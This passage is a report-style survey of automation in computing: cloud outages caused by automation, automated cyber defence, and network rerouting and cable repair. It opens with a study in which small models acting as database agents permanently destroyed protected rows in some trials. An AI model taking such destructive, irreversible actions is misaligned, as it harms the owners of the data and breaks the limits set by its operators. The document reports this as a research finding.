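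They also ran six small models as agents on nine database programs with default settings. On Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, none of 432 trials permanently lost protected rows. On MySQL and SQLite, 15 percent of trials did. Across all nine programs, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy of the orders in more than half of the trials with losses.

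### An opponent who adapts

An index adviser that is wrong one time in nine can still be very useful if it undoes its mistakes, and nobody tries to mislead it. In cyber defence, attackers look for the cases the system gets wrong, and the system can't undo the theft of data.

Antivirus software has been the most widespread automatic defence. It compares files with a list of signatures, short sequences of bytes from known malicious programs, and downloads additions to the list several times a day without asking the owner. For a long time, people at the antivirus companies worked out the signatures by hand. In 1997 Jeffrey Kephart and other IBM researchers published a design for an "immune system" that would automate this work. A computer would send a suspicious program to a central laboratory, where software would let the program infect decoys and use the results to derive a signature and a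 cure. The software would then send both to the infected computer, and afterwards to everyone else.

IBM and the antivirus company Symantec turned the design into a product. The product was a control loop of the kind IBM would propose in 2001, spread over many companies' computers. Attackers adapted by writing programs that change their own bytes with every copy, and by testing new programs against commercial scanners before releasing them. Signatures also protect everyone except a program's first victims. Antivirus makers responded by watching what programs do as well as what they look like, though this raises more false alarms.

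A signature leaves the underlying flaw in place. To remove the flaw, somebody has to find it, write a patch, and get the patch installed on every computer that runs the affected program. Automation has made a lot of progress in finding flaws, some in writing patches, and much less in installing them.

### Finding flaws and writing patches

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the first contest for machines that do the first two of these tasks. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016, seven systems defended their own programs and attacked each other's without human help. The programs ran on a simplified operating system DARPA had made for the event, so the contest did not test the systems on real software.

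Under the rules, installing a corrected program took it offline for a round, and a patch that slowed the program down lost points, so a machine had to judge whether a flaw was worth fixing. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won. It then finished last in the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference that week.

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real open-source programs in which experts had planted flaws. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes one approach to patching them, explains that teams could not interact with their systems after handing them over. The systems combined fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash, with language models that read the code, suggested inputs and wrote patches.

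According to DARPA's August 2025 results, the seven finalists together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. In both groups, they patched most of the flaws they found. A patch has to stop the crash without breaking anything else, and a program can check much of that by rerunning the input that caused the crash and the project's own tests.

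All seven teams in the contest published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found them largely unusable by anyone else because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed after the contest. The group moved the winning system, ATLANTIS, to ordinary computers, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity, in eight open-source projects. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, also reports a persistent gap between what the techniques can do and how reliable the systems are.

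Language models improved quickly after that. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software first. In June *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, in the ability to exploit flaws, meaning to turn them into working attacks. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Exploiting flaws is less useful to defenders than to attackers, although a working attack shows which flaws are urgent. Also in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the defenders' head start lasted about two months.

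### Getting the patch installed

Microsoft published a patch for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry program spread through the same flaw to more than 200,000 computers, including many in English hospitals. Finding the flaw and writing a patch did not protect computers on which nobody had installed the patch.

Administrators have reasons to delay patches, as Kephart's example of the four-month patch policy showed. Some equipment, such as a hospital scanner, runs software that only its manufacturer may change. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A model that turns flaws into attacks faster leaves administrators less time to install the patch.

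Installing updates is largely a solved problem where one company controls both the software and how it is updated. Web browsers and phones update themselves, and Oracle patches its Autonomous Database on a schedule. A wholesaler with a dozen software suppliers has to wait for each supplier's patches and then test them together. A firm that updates every customer at once avoids this delay but risks sending them all a faulty update just as quickly.

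## Outages caused by the automation itself, 2011–2026

Automatic repair can spread a fault as quickly as an automatic update can. A repair program responds to a symptom, such as an unresponsive server, with a fix that normally works. If an unusual event causes the same symptom on thousands of machines, the program applies the fix thousands of times, which can use up the storage, network capacity or healthy servers that the system needs to recover.

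Cloud companies publish reports on their worst outages, and several describe outages caused by the companies' own automation. The companies have reasons to present themselves well, but the reports are detailed and mostly unflattering.

### Amazon's storage, April 2011

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out servers and virtual disks, called volumes, and keeps copies of each volume on several storage servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), a storage server that loses contact with the holder of another copy treats that copy as lost and looks for space to make a new one. This normally takes milliseconds, during which the customer cannot read or write the volume.

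Just before 1 a.m. on 21 April 2011, AWS was upgrading the network in one of its zones in the eastern United States. One step should have moved traffic from one main router to another, but it sent the traffic to a small backup network that could not carry it, and many storage servers lost contact with all the others.

The worst damage came after AWS had reversed the mistake. With the network back, the storage servers all searched at once for space to make new copies of their data, filled what there was and kept searching. About 13 percent of the zone's volumes hung. The surge of connection attempts triggered a rare bug that crashed storage servers, and each crash left more volumes in need of a new copy. Requests to the failing zone also tied up control software that several zones shared, so customers in healthy zones had trouble creating volumes.

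Engineers stopped the spread by switching off parts of the automation. They blocked requests for new volumes in the zone, cut the zone off from the shared control software and, almost 11 hours after the outage began, stopped the storage servers from searching for space. The servers still had no space for the missing copies. AWS had designed the system not to reuse a crashed server until all its data had a new copy elsewhere, so staff had to bring in spare servers from other parts of the region. The limits that had stopped the search then made it harder to add the new servers.

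By midday on 22 April, AWS had restored all but 2.2 percent of the zone's volumes. Work on the rest took at least two more days, and AWS never recovered 0.07 percent in a consistent state. Most of the copies that the servers had been trying to replace were probably intact, on machines that were briefly unreachable. AWS changed the software so that after a large interruption, servers wait longer between attempts and try to reconnect to their old partners first.

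### Google's maintenance program, June 2019

Google uses software to prepare machines for maintenance. Before a power upgrade, for example, the software moves programs to other machines or stops them until the work is over. These programs include the ones that control Google's network, which run in several independent groups at each location so that losing one group does no harm.

Google Cloud (2019) traced its 2 June outage to two wrong settings and a bug, each harmless alone. One setting let the maintenance software stop the network control programs, and the other made the groups that ran them eligible for a rare type of maintenance. The bug let the software stop several groups at once, even in different locations. When maintenance began at one location at 11:45 a.m. Pacific time, the software stopped network control programs in several locations.

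Google had designed its network to run on its last instructions for a few minutes if it lost its control programs. When that time ran out, the network withdrew its routes between the affected locations. The remaining links became congested, and virtual servers in four of Google's cloud regions were unreachable.

An alarm reached engineers within two minutes, but they did not find the cause and halt the maintenance software until 13:01. Their diagnostic tools were competing for the same congested network, and some engineers had to travel to secure sites built for such emergencies. Stopping every copy of the control programs in a location had also erased their configuration, so engineers had to rebuild and redistribute it as well as restart the programs. Full service returned at 16:10, almost four and a half hours after the outage began.

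### Facebook's missing addresses, October 2021

On 4 October 2021 a Facebook engineer's maintenance command, meant to measure spare capacity, disconnected all the company's data centres from each other. Facebook (2021) reported that a bug kept its program for checking such commands from blocking this one.

An automatic safeguard then made the outage total. To open facebook.com, a device must first look up that name's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Facebook's DNS servers were at many smaller sites, each of which announced to the rest of the internet how to reach it. A site withdrew its announcement if it lost contact with the data centres, which was treated as a sign that its own connection was bad. When only one site has a bad connection, this sends users to a better one. This time every site had lost contact, so they all withdrew their announcements, and nobody could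 reach the DNS servers even though they were still working.

Facebook's engineers lost their usual access to the data centres, and their separate emergency network was down too. Many of their internal tools also failed because they relied on DNS. Facebook sent people to the buildings, but physical security delayed them, and the routers were designed to be hard to modify even in person.

After reconnecting the network, the engineers raised the load gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They had practised gradual recovery in drills that took a whole data centre or region offline, but none of those drills had covered the loss of the entire network.

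Martinho and Strickx, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare, followed the outage from outside and report in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that the first burst of route changes came at about 15:40 UTC and the facebook.com address returned at about 21:20. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, found that the apps took more than seven hours to become available again worldwide.

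### An empty address record, October 2025

Many AWS services depend on its database service, DynamoDB. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records that need constant updating as machines are added and removed, so AWS automated the work. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan of which addresses to use. A second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Three copies of it ran in separate zones so that losing one zone would not stop the updates.

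According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one Enactor became unusually slow on the night of 19 October 2025 while another worked at normal speed. The plan numbers below are invented.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force, and starts work | | 99 |
| 2 | Falls behind, retrying its updates | Applies plan 110 | 110 |
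| 3 | Writes plan 100 over plan 110, relying on its earlier check | Starts deleting very old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 as too old | None |

DynamoDB's main address in the region now pointed to nothing. The deletion also left the records so that no Enactor could apply a new plan, and the automation could not repair the error. Engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and corrected the records by hand by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began.

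The recovery set off a second failure. Another AWS program manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual ones, and it must renew its claim on each server every few minutes. Renewal needed DynamoDB, so the claims gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all, but attempts expired in the queue before the program reached them, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS engineers had no procedure for this. They limited new work and restarted some of the program's machines, and by 5:28 it had renewed every claim.

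New virtual servers could now start, but the software that connected them to the network had a long backlog. Health checks removed unreachable servers from service and put them back when a later check passed. The constant switching overloaded the checking system and triggered an automatic response that took more capacity out of use. Engineers turned that response off at 9:36, which returned the healthy machines to service. The event ended at 14:20, after about 14 and a half hours. The empty record accounts for fewer than three of those hours. AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

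### Microsoft's gateways, November 2026

The largest case of 2026 began on 12 November and disrupted Outlook, Teams and dozens of other Microsoft services for about 24 hours. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, so some details may change.

In July Microsoft had updated the gateway servers that carry traffic to its online services. It released the update in stages over several weeks, a precaution its Autopilot system also used, and saw no problems. The update had a bug that froze servers under certain kinds of heavy load. Microsoft's load tests had missed it because they ran on older, weaker machines that were less susceptible.

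An unrelated fault then took nearly 14 percent of gateway capacity out of service. Separately, a problem in Teams caused its traffic to switch automatically to the gateways that also carried e-mail. If each gateway had been at 80 percent of the load that would freeze it, losing 14 percent of them would have raised the rest to 93 percent (80 / 0.86), and a further tenth from Teams would have raised them to 102 percent. In this example, either event alone would have left the gateways below the load that freezes them.

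As gateways froze, Microsoft's traffic software sent their users to healthy ones, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateways had stopped responding. Engineers needed about three hours from the first alert to determine that traffic had not grown and that the surviving gateways were carrying the load of the frozen ones. Restarting servers did not help at first, because they froze again when traffic returned.

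### Why the spares failed too

All of these companies had spare machines, but spares protect a system only if they fail separately. If each of three copies of a program is down on one day in 100, independently of the others, all three are down together on one day in a million. If a maintenance program also mistakenly stops all three on one day in 10,000, they are down together on about 101 days in a million, and a fourth copy would hardly help. Google's maintenance software was a shared cause of this kind, and so was the rule that every Facebook site followed when it lost contact. At AWS, the spare copies were part of the cause, because one Enactor overwrote the work of another.

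Automatic retrying is a milder form of the same problem. One program retrying a failed connection does no harm, but during Facebook's outage, retries by millions of apps and users gave DNS services around the world 30 times their usual number of queries. On 13 November 2026, a US aviation network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and the authorities grounded flights nationwide. The early hypothesis was that a newly installed router in Arkansas had triggered the incident (Hochstein, 2026, *Incidents in the news*).

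Recovery also took longer because the repair tools depended on what had failed. Engineers can easily create this circular dependence by accident, because they naturally build diagnostic tools that use the company's own network and address-lookup system. Facebook lost its emergency network along with its main one. Amazon in 2011, Google and Facebook all had to send people or move machines, although no cable had broken. An operator, whether a person or an AI, that could act only through Facebook's network would have been locked out.

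Other automation failed because it met a state its designers had not considered, such as the empty DNS record. In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up program meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), it withdrew about 1,100 blocks, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought to Cloudflare, and the outage lasted six hours. A controller that makes a system match its declared state would also carry out an empty declaration.

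One remedy is to limit how much a program may change at once. Microsoft's Autopilot already had such a limit in 2007, and after the 2025 outage AWS planned one for the capacity that its health checks could remove. However, a limit also delays replacing servers when a thousand of them really have failed.

### The work that automation leaves

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the position of the people who have to take over in such moments, focusing on industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate because they think the operator is unreliable, but that designers make mistakes too, and leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.

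Those tasks are the difficult ones, and the operator gets little practice at them. An experienced operator adjusting a plant by hand makes a few moves and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around its target. Skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching the automation may perform like a beginner when it fails. Operators also need time to learn what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

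Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happens, so a machine must raise the alarm, and somebody must notice if the alarm breaks. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need people to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

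She recommended practice at the controls, simulators, and training in general strategies, since no one can rehearse an unknown fault. Facebook's drills follow this advice, and the company credited them with its smooth restart.

The outages support the first half of Bainbridge's argument. In 2025, AWS's engineers faced a failure that no procedure covered, while a large part of the internet was disrupted. The evidence that operators' skills fade is weaker. None of the companies blamed a lack of practice, and Google's engineers found the original cause in 76 minutes and AWS's in 50. Many of these engineers had also built the systems, which plant operators rarely do. Bainbridge's point about attention matters less here because programs do the monitoring.

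### Whether automated systems fail less

Automation that leaves people with harder emergencies could still be worth having if it prevents enough ordinary ones. Bainbridge accepted that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator. People could hardly keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date by hand, and they would make mistakes if they tried. AWS lists seven major events from August 2019 to October 2025, about one a year, though the company decides what counts as major.

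Whether automated repair reduces total downtime depends on how often it causes a large outage, as an invented example shows. A company has 10,000 machine failures a year, and each interrupts service for one customer in 10,000. If people take two hours to repair each failure, the average customer loses two hours a year. Software that repairs each in a minute cuts this to one minute, but once every ten years it causes a 14.5-hour outage for everyone. That adds an average of 87 minutes a year, for a total of 88, so the customer is still better off. If the large outage comes every five years, the total is 175 minutes and the customer is worse off. Averages also understate the harm of a large outage, because a shop whose payment system, supplier and bank all fail on the same day has no alternative to use.

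Figures for this comparison are scarce. The best-known statistics come from the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that the share of data-centre operators who had an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2025, though the fall has slowed to two or three percentage points a year. Of the operators' most significant outages, one in ten was serious or severe, about the same as the year before, and one in five cost more than a million dollars.

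The decline happened while companies were automating more, which is evidence against the claim that automation has made computing less reliable overall, but it does not show that automation caused the decline. Power problems were the main cause of 45 percent of the operators' latest impactful outages, and better generators or batteries would reduce those without any self-repairing software. Operators put monitoring, electrical upgrades, better procedures and training ahead of automation when asked which investments had most improved reliability.

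In a separate Uptime survey in early 2026, which covered failures of computing services more broadly, nearly one in five respondents reported none in the past three years, nine percentage points more than in 2024. Donnellan and colleagues suggest that automatic rerouting and switching to spare systems may be part of the reason, but that some faults may have become harder to see. They add that network automation also raises the risk of cascading failures.

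The surveys are anonymous, the answers vary with the respondent's job, and the sample changes from year to year. They also count operators that had an outage, which is a poor measure of how many customers each outage affected. AWS's October failure, which affected thousands of companies, is one of 122 entries for 2025 in Uptime's separate list of outages in the news. Uptime classed it as a networking and configuration error because its categories do not include automation. The surveys also omit faults that software repaired before anyone noticed, which are the main evidence that defenders of automation would need.

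## Cable cuts: what networks recover by themselves and what people repair

Such surveys miss faults like cable cuts, because software usually restores service before customers can complain. Anchors, fishing gear and occasional earthquakes damage submarine communications cables 150 to 200 times a year. According to the International Cable Protection Committee's *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), most of this damage does not disrupt service, because networks reroute the traffic immediately. The cable stays broken until people repair it, which takes hours on land and usually weeks at sea.

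### The first second

When an excavator cuts a fibre cable between two cities, the laser at one end keeps shining, but its light no longer reaches the other end. The receiving equipment there detects the loss within about 10 milliseconds.

If the operator has built a protection ring, the network can switch paths without calculating a new route. The sites on a ring form a closed circle, so data can travel between any two of them in either direction. In the simplest design, the sender transmits the same data both ways, and the receiver switches to the second signal if the first fails. Telephone companies' standards allow 50 milliseconds for this, short enough that callers hear a click at most. A link carrying 6 terabits a second loses about 37 gigabytes in that time, and the computers at each end send most of it again. This design uses half of the ring's capacity to carry duplicates.

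Networks that cannot afford so much duplication leave recovery to their routers, the machines that pass data from one link to the next. Each router holds a map of the network. The routers beside the cut notify all the others, and every router deletes the dead link from its map and recalculates its routes, usually with a shortest-path method that Dijkstra published in 1959. This takes between a fraction of a second and several seconds. Until every router has updated its map, two routers may pass the same data back and forth. Many routers therefore store a backup route and use it until the recalculation finishes.

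The shortest detour may not have room for all the diverted traffic, though. Suppose the cut link carried 6 terabits a second, the shortest detour has room for 3, and a longer one has room for 10. Routers that look only at distance will send all 6 down the shortest detour and lose half. A central controller, which collects measurements from the whole network, can send 3 down each. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes the controller that does this for the private network between Google's data centres. The controller acts more slowly than the routers, so it improves on their emergency routes after those have taken effect.

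Rerouting traffic between different companies' networks takes even longer. Each company announces only which addresses it can reach, and after a large cut these announcements can take minutes to settle.

### From Baran's network to the modern router

The idea of a network that reroutes traffic around damage by itself is about 40 years older than IBM's manifesto. In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, studied how American military communications could survive a nuclear attack. Long-distance calls passed through a small number of switching centres, and destroying those would cut off everything connected to them. Baran's series of reports, *On Distributed Communications* (1964), proposed a mesh in which every station connected to several neighbours and none was essential.

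Baran simulated attacks on such meshes and counted how many of the surviving stations could still reach each other. With about three times as many links as were needed to join all the stations, the network held together under very heavy attack, and adding more links helped little.

A mesh also needs a way to choose routes when nobody has an accurate map. Baran divided messages into standard blocks, each carrying a count of the links it had crossed. If blocks from Boston reached a station with a count of 3 over one link and 7 over another, the station sent traffic for Boston over the first. If that link failed, it used the next best. Old counts gradually lost their influence, so the station adapted as the damage changed. Each station was therefore running a control loop that learned from the network's own traffic and needed only local information.

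AT&T was not interested in building a network that used packets and adaptive routing. The ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, adopted both when it opened in 1969, and the internet grew from it.

The ARPANET also showed that such a system can fail without a cable break. On 27 October 1980 it was unusable for several hours. Its routers numbered their status notices from 0 to 63 and then started again at 0, so a router judged which of two notices was newer by their positions on a circle. Faulty hardware produced three versions of one router's notice, numbered 8, 40 and 44. By this rule, 40 was newer than 8, 44 was newer than 40, and 8 was newer than 44. Every router kept replacing each version with the next and passing it on, and the notices crowded out ordinary traffic. Rosen (1981) traced the cause in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*. Engineers ended the outage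 by changing the routers' software to ignore the notices.

In Dijkstra's terms, the routing was not self-stabilising, because it could enter a state from which it never returned to normal. Radia Perlman (1983), in *Fault-Tolerant Broadcast of Routing Information*, redesigned the method so that routers recover from any set of bad notices once the faulty equipment is off the network. Her version used sequence numbers that do not wrap round and notices that expire with age. Large networks still use descendants of it, one of the few cases in which the mathematics of self-repair was applied directly to everyday infrastructure.

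### When the spare capacity runs out

Rerouting works only if the surviving links have enough spare capacity. Suppose three links join two regions, each with a capacity of 10 terabits a second and carrying 6, so total traffic is 18. After one cut, the other two can carry all 18, each running at 90 percent of capacity. After a second cut, the last link can carry only 10 of the 18, and the other 8 can't get through.

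More generally, if *N* equal links each run at a share *u* of their capacity, all the traffic survives *k* cuts only when

*u* ≤ 1 − *k*/*N*.

An operator with three links can fill them to 67 percent of capacity and still survive one cut. To survive two, the operator can fill them to only 33 percent, which leaves two-thirds of a very expensive system idle when no links are cut.

No routing method can avoid this shortfall, but a controller can choose which 8 terabits a second to hold back. If 4 of the 18 are calls and payments, and 14 are copies of files moving between data centres, it can send all the calls and payments and 6 terabits a second of the copies, and delay the rest. Google could run B4's links at about 70 percent of capacity on average, roughly twice the normal level or more, because much of its traffic could be delayed in this way. B4's engineers gave each application a function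 that set its share of the bandwidth, much as Unity's managers had put a value on servers. An internet provider can delay less of its traffic, since most of its customers are waiting for a response.

Vietnam's operators have run into the limits of rerouting. They were routing traffic around four simultaneous submarine cable faults after earlier outages had already cut the country's international capacity by about 30 percent, according to CircleID's *Cable Faults Cut Vietnam's International Internet Capacity by 30%*.

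### Mending a cable on land

While the software moves the traffic, the operator looks for the break. A test instrument sends a short pulse of light into the dead fibre and times the echo. Light travels through the glass at about 204,000 kilometres a second. If the echo returns after 600 microseconds, the pulse has made a round trip, so

*distance* = 204,000 × 0.0006 / 2 ≈ 61 km.

A timing error of one microsecond shifts the estimated distance to the break by only about 100 metres. Matching 61 kilometres of fibre to a place on a map is harder, because the fibre is longer than the road above it. Installers leave coils of spare cable in underground chambers, and the fibres twist inside the cable. The operator needs good records of where the coils are.

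Then a crew drives out. Before digging, it may need a permit from the road authority, and other companies have to mark their gas pipes and power lines. The crew replaces the damaged stretch, which means joining every fibre at both ends. For a cable with 288 fibres, that is 576 splices. A splicing machine lines up two fibre ends and melts them together with an electric arc. At three minutes each, one machine would need almost 29 hours. If the fibres come in flat ribbons of 12 and the machine can splice a whole ribbon at once, the job takes 48 splices and under two and a half hours.

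Statistics on cuts to land cables are patchy because thousands of companies own the cables and few publish figures. Wayne Grover's textbook *Mesh-Based Survivable Networks* (2003) cites American figures of three cuts a year for every 1,000 miles of long-distance cable and 13 for every 1,000 miles of cable in cities. These figures are old but indicate the scale. The Common Ground Alliance, an American association that tries to prevent digging accidents, counted nearly 190,000 cases of damage to buried pipes and lines in 2023. Telecommunications lines were damaged most often.

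The 2018 study of Facebook's networks, a rare look at one company's long-distance links, covered 18 months of repair records for sites that each had at least three fibre links to the rest of the network. Half of the sites went more than 1,710 hours, about ten weeks, between occasions when all their links were down, and half recovered within 10 hours. These failures include planned fibre maintenance as well as accidental cuts. Even so, three links evidently gave less protection than multiplying their separate odds of failure would suggest.

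In October 2025, Digicel Haiti, a large provider in Haiti, reported two cuts on its international fibre. Cloudflare, which measures internet traffic, saw the company's traffic start to fall at 14:30 local time and come close to zero by 16:00. Digicel announced the repair of the first fibre at 17:33. Three hours is quick for a repair, but for part of that time rerouting could do almost nothing for Digicel's customers.

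### A repair at sea

Submarine cables break much less often per kilometre than land cables. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025) reports an average of 200 repairs a year from 2015 to 2024. The world had about 1.5 million kilometres of submarine cable in 2024, which works out to roughly 0.13 repairs a year per 1,000 kilometres, against 1.9 cuts for long-distance land cable in Grover's figures. The number of repairs has stayed level while the length of cable grew by half, probably because companies now bury cables deeper and choose safer routes. ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, puts the number for 2025 at over 170.

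People cause 70 to 80 percent of the faults by accident, mostly with fishing gear and anchors, and most damage happens in water less than 300 metres deep. The International Cable Protection Committee puts deliberate damage at under 1 percent, though it does not investigate causes itself. A submarine cable carries electricity to power the amplifiers along its length. Constable and colleagues report that in about half of all faults, something scrapes away the insulation and current leaks into the sea, but the glass stays intact. Some of these faults can be located only to within a few kilometres.

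The repair needs a ship. The *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), which ITU produced with the cable committee, lists the repair stages and how long each usually takes.

| Stage | Usual duration |
|---|---|
| Test the cable from shore and locate the fault | 1–3 days |
| Find a ship, load spare cable, get permits | 3–5 days |
| Sail to the fault | 2–5 days, but over 10 in remote areas |
| Find the cable, raise it and cut out the damage | Hours to several days |
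| Splice in a new section | 1–3 days |
| Lower and bury the cable | 1–2 days |
| Final tests | Under 1 day |

The crew drags a hook along the seabed or sends down a remotely operated vehicle to find the cable. Once the cable is on deck, specialists join a new section to each end. The ship has to hold its position for at least 24 hours per joint, so the crew may have to wait for calmer weather. The specialists must requalify every two years, and they lose the skill if they do not practise.

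### Fifty days before the ship starts work

The stages before a ship starts work add up to between 6 and 13 days, but the average wait was more than 50 days in 2024, up from under 20 in 2012. A few cables that lay broken for months in conflict zones will have raised the average, but most of the gap must be time spent waiting for a ship or for permission, because sailing and splicing don't take that long.

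About 70 ships in the world can repair cables, but many mainly lay new ones, and only 20 to 25 work chiefly on repairs. Constable and colleagues instead count 62 ships that lay or repair telecommunications cables, 19 of which have contracts dedicated to maintenance. Around 80 percent of the 62 entered service more than 20 years ago. Six of the ships that do repairs are more than 40 years old, the age at which owners expect to retire them, and 15 maintenance ships will need replacing by 2040.

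Owners hesitate to replace them because a good repair service needs idle ships. The mathematics of waiting lines that applied to the web shop's servers applies here too. For a single ship and faults that arrive at random, the simplest formula is

*average time from fault to repair = length of a job / (1 − share of time the ship is busy)*.

If a repair takes 15 days and the only ship is busy 60 percent of the time, the average cable is back in service after 37.5 days. At 70 percent it takes 50 days, and at 90 percent it takes 150. Real fleets have shorter queues because several ships can share the work, but an earthquake that breaks six cables at once makes the queues longer. Constable and colleagues would keep a ship busy at most 60 percent of the time. Allowing 70 percent would reduce the number of repair ships the world needs in 2040 from about 22 to 19, but outages would last longer. Half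 of the cable owners in their survey said they would pay more for shorter queues, and 30 percent said they would not.

Repair ships are also stationed far from some countries. Africa's only permanently stationed repair ship is at Cape Town, more than 10 days' sailing from a fault off the north of the continent. A ship can usually attend to a fault in the North Atlantic within three to five days, but takes 12 to 18 days for one off West Africa.

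Permits also delay repairs. A repair in a country's coastal waters may need approval from several ministries, customs clearance for the spare cable and immigration papers for the crew. ITU's working groups recommend two sensible changes that governments, not engineers, would have to make: approving ships and crews before anything breaks, and giving cable companies a single office to deal with.

### Two cuts that rerouting could not hide equally

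On 14 March 2024, an underwater rockslide probably broke four cables off the coast of Côte d'Ivoire. According to the Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024), 13 countries lost some or nearly all of their internet connection.

Countries that could reach a cable outside the slide did much better. Traffic on Google's new Equiano cable, which does not land in Côte d'Ivoire, rose fourfold as operators sent data overland to reach it. Landlocked Niger stayed online through satellite links and a land route through Burkina Faso to Benin. Microsoft's services failed even in some African countries that the cuts had not touched directly, but Microsoft restored them the same day by rerouting traffic.

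Côte d'Ivoire had five cables and still suffered a near-total outage, because four ran through the same stretch of seabed. The fifth kept working but could not replace the other four. An operator can therefore learn little about safety from the number of cables unless it also knows where they run, and cable companies keep the exact routes confidential.

SAT-3 was the first of the four cables to return to service, after 23 days. TechCentral (2024) reported on 30 April that WACS was due back that day, after 47 days, and that ships had sailed thousands of kilometres for the repairs. In April, the owners of MainOne, the last of the four due back, expected to finish repairs between 5 and 16 May. Google's engineers and the African operators had rerouted much of the traffic long before then.

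On 6 September 2025, several Red Sea cables failed near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025) reported that connections slowed in several countries, including India and Pakistan, and that Microsoft warned of delays on its cloud service. Rerouted traffic travels farther, and an extra 10,000 kilometres of fibre adds about 100 milliseconds to every round trip, however well the software chooses the route. *Microsoft Says Azure Service Fine After Red Sea Cables Cut* (Barton, 2025) reported that Microsoft said later the same day that it no longer detected any problem. This is the company's own account, but it fits with the large capacity Microsoft can rent or own on other routes.

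Microsoft rerouted traffic in less than a day, but repairs to three of the four damaged cables took five months. The fourth was still out of service when TeleGeography's *Navigating Hostile Waters* described the repairs.

An earlier Red Sea incident shows how getting permission can delay repairs for months. In February 2024 the anchor of the Rubymar, a cargo ship that Houthi fighters had hit with a missile, cut three cables. Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* found no loss of traffic in the four East African countries that the cuts had reportedly affected, which is good independent evidence for rerouting. But the cables lay off Yemen, which has two rival governments, and CircleID's *Damaged Internet Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea* (2024) describes months of negotiation with both. In May the internationally recognised government approved repairs to two of the cables and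 refused the third. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Damaged Internet Subsea Cables Repaired in Red Sea*, it objected to TeleYemen, one of the cable's owners, and opened a criminal investigation into the firm.

Repairs go much faster when a ship is free and nobody objects. Repair ships mended two Baltic cables within two weeks in November 2024, with no interruption to service. Another Red Sea cable, PEACE, broke in March 2025 well away from Yemen and was working again in about three weeks, according to dates in Gulf News' *Red Sea cable chaos* (2025). A separate fault disabled the part of WACS between the two Congos, and the cable returned to service after 18 days, two days ahead of schedule. Congo Telecom says its backup links kept customers connected in the meantime (Telecompaper, *WACS subsea cable completes repairs after 29 October disruption*).

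### How autonomous telephone companies are

TM Forum, an industry association, defines a six-level scale of self-management for telecommunications operators. It resembles the five-level scale that IBM published in 2003.

| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Shows measurements; people do the rest |
| 1 | Assisted | Carries out repetitive steps that people have set up |
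| 2 | Partial | Runs a control loop for some equipment, under set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional | Adapts to changing conditions within one part of the network |
| 4 | High | Predicts and resolves problems across several parts |
| 5 | Full | Manages every service and every part throughout its life |

China Mobile, which has more subscribers than any other operator, aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. Announcements of level 4 generally concern one task, such as handling faults in a mobile network, and the company's staff may still do other tasks by hand. The evidence usually comes from the operator or its equipment supplier.

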